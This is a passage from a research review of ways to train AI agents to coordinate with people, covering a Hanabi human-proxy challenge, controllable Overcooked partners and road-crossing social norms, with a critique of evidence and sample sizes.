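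- The proxies knew about as much as people did about the cards they chose to play.
- The proxies played well with cloned models. One three-player cloned model averaged only 7.2 points with its own copies but 18.9 with two proxies.

For comparison, they refined the same cloned model without the KL penalty. It averaged only 6.9 with two proxies, which suggests that the penalty preserved human conventions. But this version also played poorly in general, averaging 4.0 with its own copies, so the loss of human conventions doesn't fully explain its low score with the proxies.

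None of these checks involved live games with people. Dizdarević and colleagues call such games the ultimate validation and leave them to future work. The proxies also represent people who know the H-group conventions. Those conventions allow a range of styles, but a beginner who had never heard of them would play differently.

The organisers keep the proxies on their own server. If researchers could download them, they could train agents against them until the agents fitted the proxies' quirks, and the proxies would no longer be held out. Each team registers its experiment in advance and gets a single run of 1,000 games. The organisers released only 3,079 human games for training, partly to encourage methods that need little human data.

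These are the first results, out of 25 points:

| Agent | Two players: mean | Two players: median | Three players: mean | Three players: median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off-belief learning | 21.0 | 22 | – | – |
| Best response to a cloned human | 19.4 | 20 | 11.9 | 12 |
| Practice with a varied population | 14.0 | 16 | 11.6 | 6 |
| Other-Play | 13.9 | 19 | 12.9 | 18 |
| Cloned human refined with a KL penalty | 12.8 | 15 | 14.0 | 16 |
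| Self-play | 10.2 | 14 | 6.3 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1, told the conventions | 9.9 | 0 | 14.6 | 18 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.4 | 0 | 14.4 | 18 |
| Cloned human | 2.1 | 0 | 3.3 | 0 |

Off-belief learning and Other-Play use no human data and are designed to stop an agent from settling on arbitrary conventions that a new partner wouldn't share. The organisers had no three-player version of off-belief learning to test. DeepSeek-R1, a language model, played only 100 games in each setting.

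The cloned human predicted people's moves better than the other agents did, but it was the worst partner. In the two-player game, the best response to a cloned human predicted people's moves very badly but was the second-best partner.

Human data helped much more when there was a lot of it. A best response to a model cloned from the full dataset averaged 22.6 with two players and 18.8 with three. The proxies came from the same games, so this isn't a fully held-out result. Still, the two-player score nearly equals the 22.8 that the proxies score with each other, so an added reward would have little left to improve with that much data.

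The language-model results are already out of date. Chirra and colleagues gave newer models a workspace in which to write, run and revise a program that plays the game. Models given a description of the basic H-group conventions wrote programs that beat earlier methods when paired with Will-Hanabi, a bot from the Hanabi community that follows those conventions. The researchers then trained agents by self-play while keeping the agents' choices close to a program's. Those agents got the highest scores in the study with both Will-Hanabi and the challenge's proxies. The comparison didn't include an agent whose reward was computed from a human model.

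### People's preferences about controlling their partner

McDonald and Gonzalez (2025), in *Controllable Complementarity*, tested whether people prefer an Overcooked partner they can control. Their agent earned the task reward plus

ω₁ × (agent delivers a soup) + ω₂ × (agent puts an onion in a pot) + ω₃ × (agent plates a soup).

The program drew new reward weights for every practice game and gave them to the agent as an input. After training, a person can therefore change the agent's behaviour by setting each weight to −1 (discourage), 0 (neutral) or 1 (encourage). The researchers wrote these rewards by hand, without using a model of human behaviour.

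In the first experiment, 59 people played pairs of 45-second rounds, one with this agent at neutral settings and one with an ordinary self-play agent. Each person compared the two agents twice on each of the five layouts. On every layout except Forced Coordination, teams with the new agent delivered significantly more soups, and most people preferred it. In Forced Coordination, one cook does all three rewarded jobs, so the rewards didn't encourage the other cook to vary its behaviour.

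The self-play agent had the same training settings but no added reward, so this comparison comes close to isolating the reward's effect on coordination with people. But the random weights also made the rewarded agent's practice partners more varied, and McDonald and Gonzalez credit that variety for the improvement.

In the second experiment, 116 participants each played ten rounds on each of two layouts. They played three rounds with a partner whose settings they chose, three with a partner whose settings they could see but not change, and three with a partner whose settings were hidden. They picked a partner for the tenth round.

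After each round, people rated their partner on a 21-step scale. After adjustment for score, layout and settings, the controllable partner was rated 1.55 steps more effective and 1.39 steps more enjoyable than the partner whose settings were hidden. It was rated 0.94 steps more effective and 0.83 steps more enjoyable than the partner whose settings people could see but not change, with no difference in how predictable it seemed. Each extra soup was associated with a 0.63-step increase in enjoyment, so the 0.83-step difference was equivalent to about 1.3 extra soups a round. The researchers' statistical model predicts that most people would choose the controllable partner for the last round on every layout.

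On three layouts, people tended to encourage one job and discourage the other, even though other settings scored as well or better. McDonald and Gonzalez interpret this as a preference for a predictable partner. Alternatively, three rounds may have been too few for people to learn which settings worked best. Either way, people may choose an agent for reasons other than its score, so a study of an added reward should offer the same controls with every agent.

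### Social norms at a road crossing

In *Learning social norms enhances compatibility in dynamic human–AI coordination*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied a game in which a pedestrian and a vehicle approach the same crossing. Each player starts with 50 points and loses some for changing speed. The first to cross gains 50. After a collision, the vehicle's score is −100 and the pedestrian's is −150.

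First, 96 adults played 3,456 games with one another. In the games that went well, the outcome became predictable early, and one player gave way to the other, usually to the one with the better starting position or speed. The researchers turned these patterns into instructions for language models. The models were too slow to play live, so the researchers trained small networks to imitate the choices that one of them, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, made under four sets of instructions.

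Another 24 adults then played 72 games each, 18 with each network. They believed that some of their partners were people. These are the results for the network based on the social norms:

| Compared with | Difference in the two players' total score |
|---|---|
| Plain description of the game | Nearly four times as high |
| Instructions to infer the other player's intention first | 51% higher |
| Two people playing each other | 43% higher |
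| Instructions to put avoiding collisions first | 12% higher |

People paired with the social-norms network averaged 68 points each. Together with the percentages, this implies that people averaged about 42 when they played each other, so they also benefited from playing with the network. The percentages also imply totals of roughly 30 points for the plain network, 107 for the cautious one and 120 for the one with the norms. A simple instruction to avoid collisions could therefore provide most of the improvement over the plain network.

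The researchers also trained networks directly on the human games. A network trained to imitate only the most successful games did worse against other programs than one trained to imitate every game, probably because its training data had no examples of people recovering from a bad start. Developers who remove poor games before training a model to imitate human players may create the same weakness.

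A further experiment used the norms as an added reward in reinforcement learning. A network trained on the human games estimated who would cross first and whether there would be a collision. The agent lost reward when the outcome stayed uncertain for too long and when both players pushed ahead or both gave way, and it gained reward when the two players' expected total score rose. Its estimated collision risk settled at about 5%, compared with 15% for an agent without the added reward, and it had the highest score of ten programs in a tournament.

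No people played with this agent. The researchers had doubled its penalty for likely collisions, so the norms may not explain the lower risk. It had also practised with the same kinds of program that made up most of the tournament, so the tournament wasn't a test with unfamiliar partners.

### What BCR-DRL's authors say about real people

In the conclusion of the BCR-DRL paper, Hao and colleagues mention preliminary experiments in which the agent coordinated better with real people than with cloned human models. Rewards rose as people got used to the game, while the models sometimes froze.

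This is weak evidence for the method. Hao and colleagues don't report how many people played, on which layouts, or what they scored. More importantly, they compare two kinds of partner for one agent, not two agents with the same partner. A partner who learns and doesn't freeze should help almost any agent, including one trained on task reward alone, as people helped the self-play agents in 2019, so the observation is better evidence of the cloned models' weaknesses than of the bonuses' benefits.

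### How many people a test needs

Suppose each participant tries two agents and says which is better, and the true win rate for one of them is 58%. To have an 80% chance of telling this apart from 50% at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs about

*n* = [(1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(0.58 × 0.42)) / 0.08]² ≈ 304 people.

Here 1.96 comes from the 5% significance level, 0.84 comes from the 80% chance of detecting the difference, and 0.08 is the size of that difference. With 150 people, the chance of detecting it falls to about half.

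Many Overcooked studies are much smaller. *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) had 40 participants, who each played six rounds with different agents in random order. A study in which 40 people each gave one verdict would have only about a 17% chance of detecting a 58% win rate. The true win rate would have to be about 72% for the chance of detection to reach 80%.

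Asking each person for several verdicts helps, though less than recruiting more people, because one person's verdicts tend to agree. With five verdicts per person and a correlation of 0.2 between them, each verdict carries about 56% as much information as an independent one (1/(1 + 4 × 0.2)). The study then needs about 110 people. The 283-person study of writing assistants could detect a win rate of 58% because it also collected repeated choices from each person.

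More participants can't make up for too few training runs. If 300 people all play with the same two trained agents, the result may reflect one lucky run. The 40-person study reduced this risk by picking each agent at random from five training runs.

### Which methods people have tested

The table shows who played with each method in the studies that introduced it or compared it with others.

| Method | People who took part | What they compared it with |
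|---|---|---|
| Best response to a cloned human | 60 | Self-play and population-trained agents |
| Practice partners with hidden preferences | 60 | Agents trained with other partners |
| GAMMA's generated partners | 80 | Agents trained with a cloned human or varied partners |
| Specialists chosen by predicted intentions | None | – |
| Influence reward | None | – |
| Reward for true, useful messages | None | – |
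| Stability reward | 18, split between two robots | A newer method, which did better |
| Reward for distinct skills (2023) | 72 | Other agents, but not the same one without the reward |
| Reward for distinct skills (2026) | 24 | The 2023 method |
| PACE's reward for identifying its partner | 73 | Other agents, including Zhang and colleagues', which did better |
| Rewards for predicting beliefs, meeting others or being predictable | None | – |
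| Two-way mutual information reward | None | – |
| Reward for joint effects | None | – |
| Empowerment, variance substitute | 20 | The same copilot without the reward |
| Empowerment, contrastive estimate | None | – |
| Empowerment for coding assistants | 18 | An untrained assistant |
| Joint empowerment of user and bystander | None | – |
| Goal-based measure of human power | None | – |
| Potential-based shaping | None | – |
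| BCR-DRL | Number not reported | Simulated partners |
| Assistant trained with a fitted user simulator | 283 | An untrained assistant and one trained with a role-player |
| Assistant trained on its simulator's own ratings | None | – |
| Simulator trained to pass for a real user | 360, who judged single messages | Simulators trained in other ways |
| Adjustable behaviour rewards | 59 | A self-play agent without them |
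| Social norms as an added reward | None | – |

Only the variance substitute and the adjustable behaviour rewards have been tested by having people play with closely matched agents, one trained with the reward and one without. Neither reward uses a model fitted to human behaviour.
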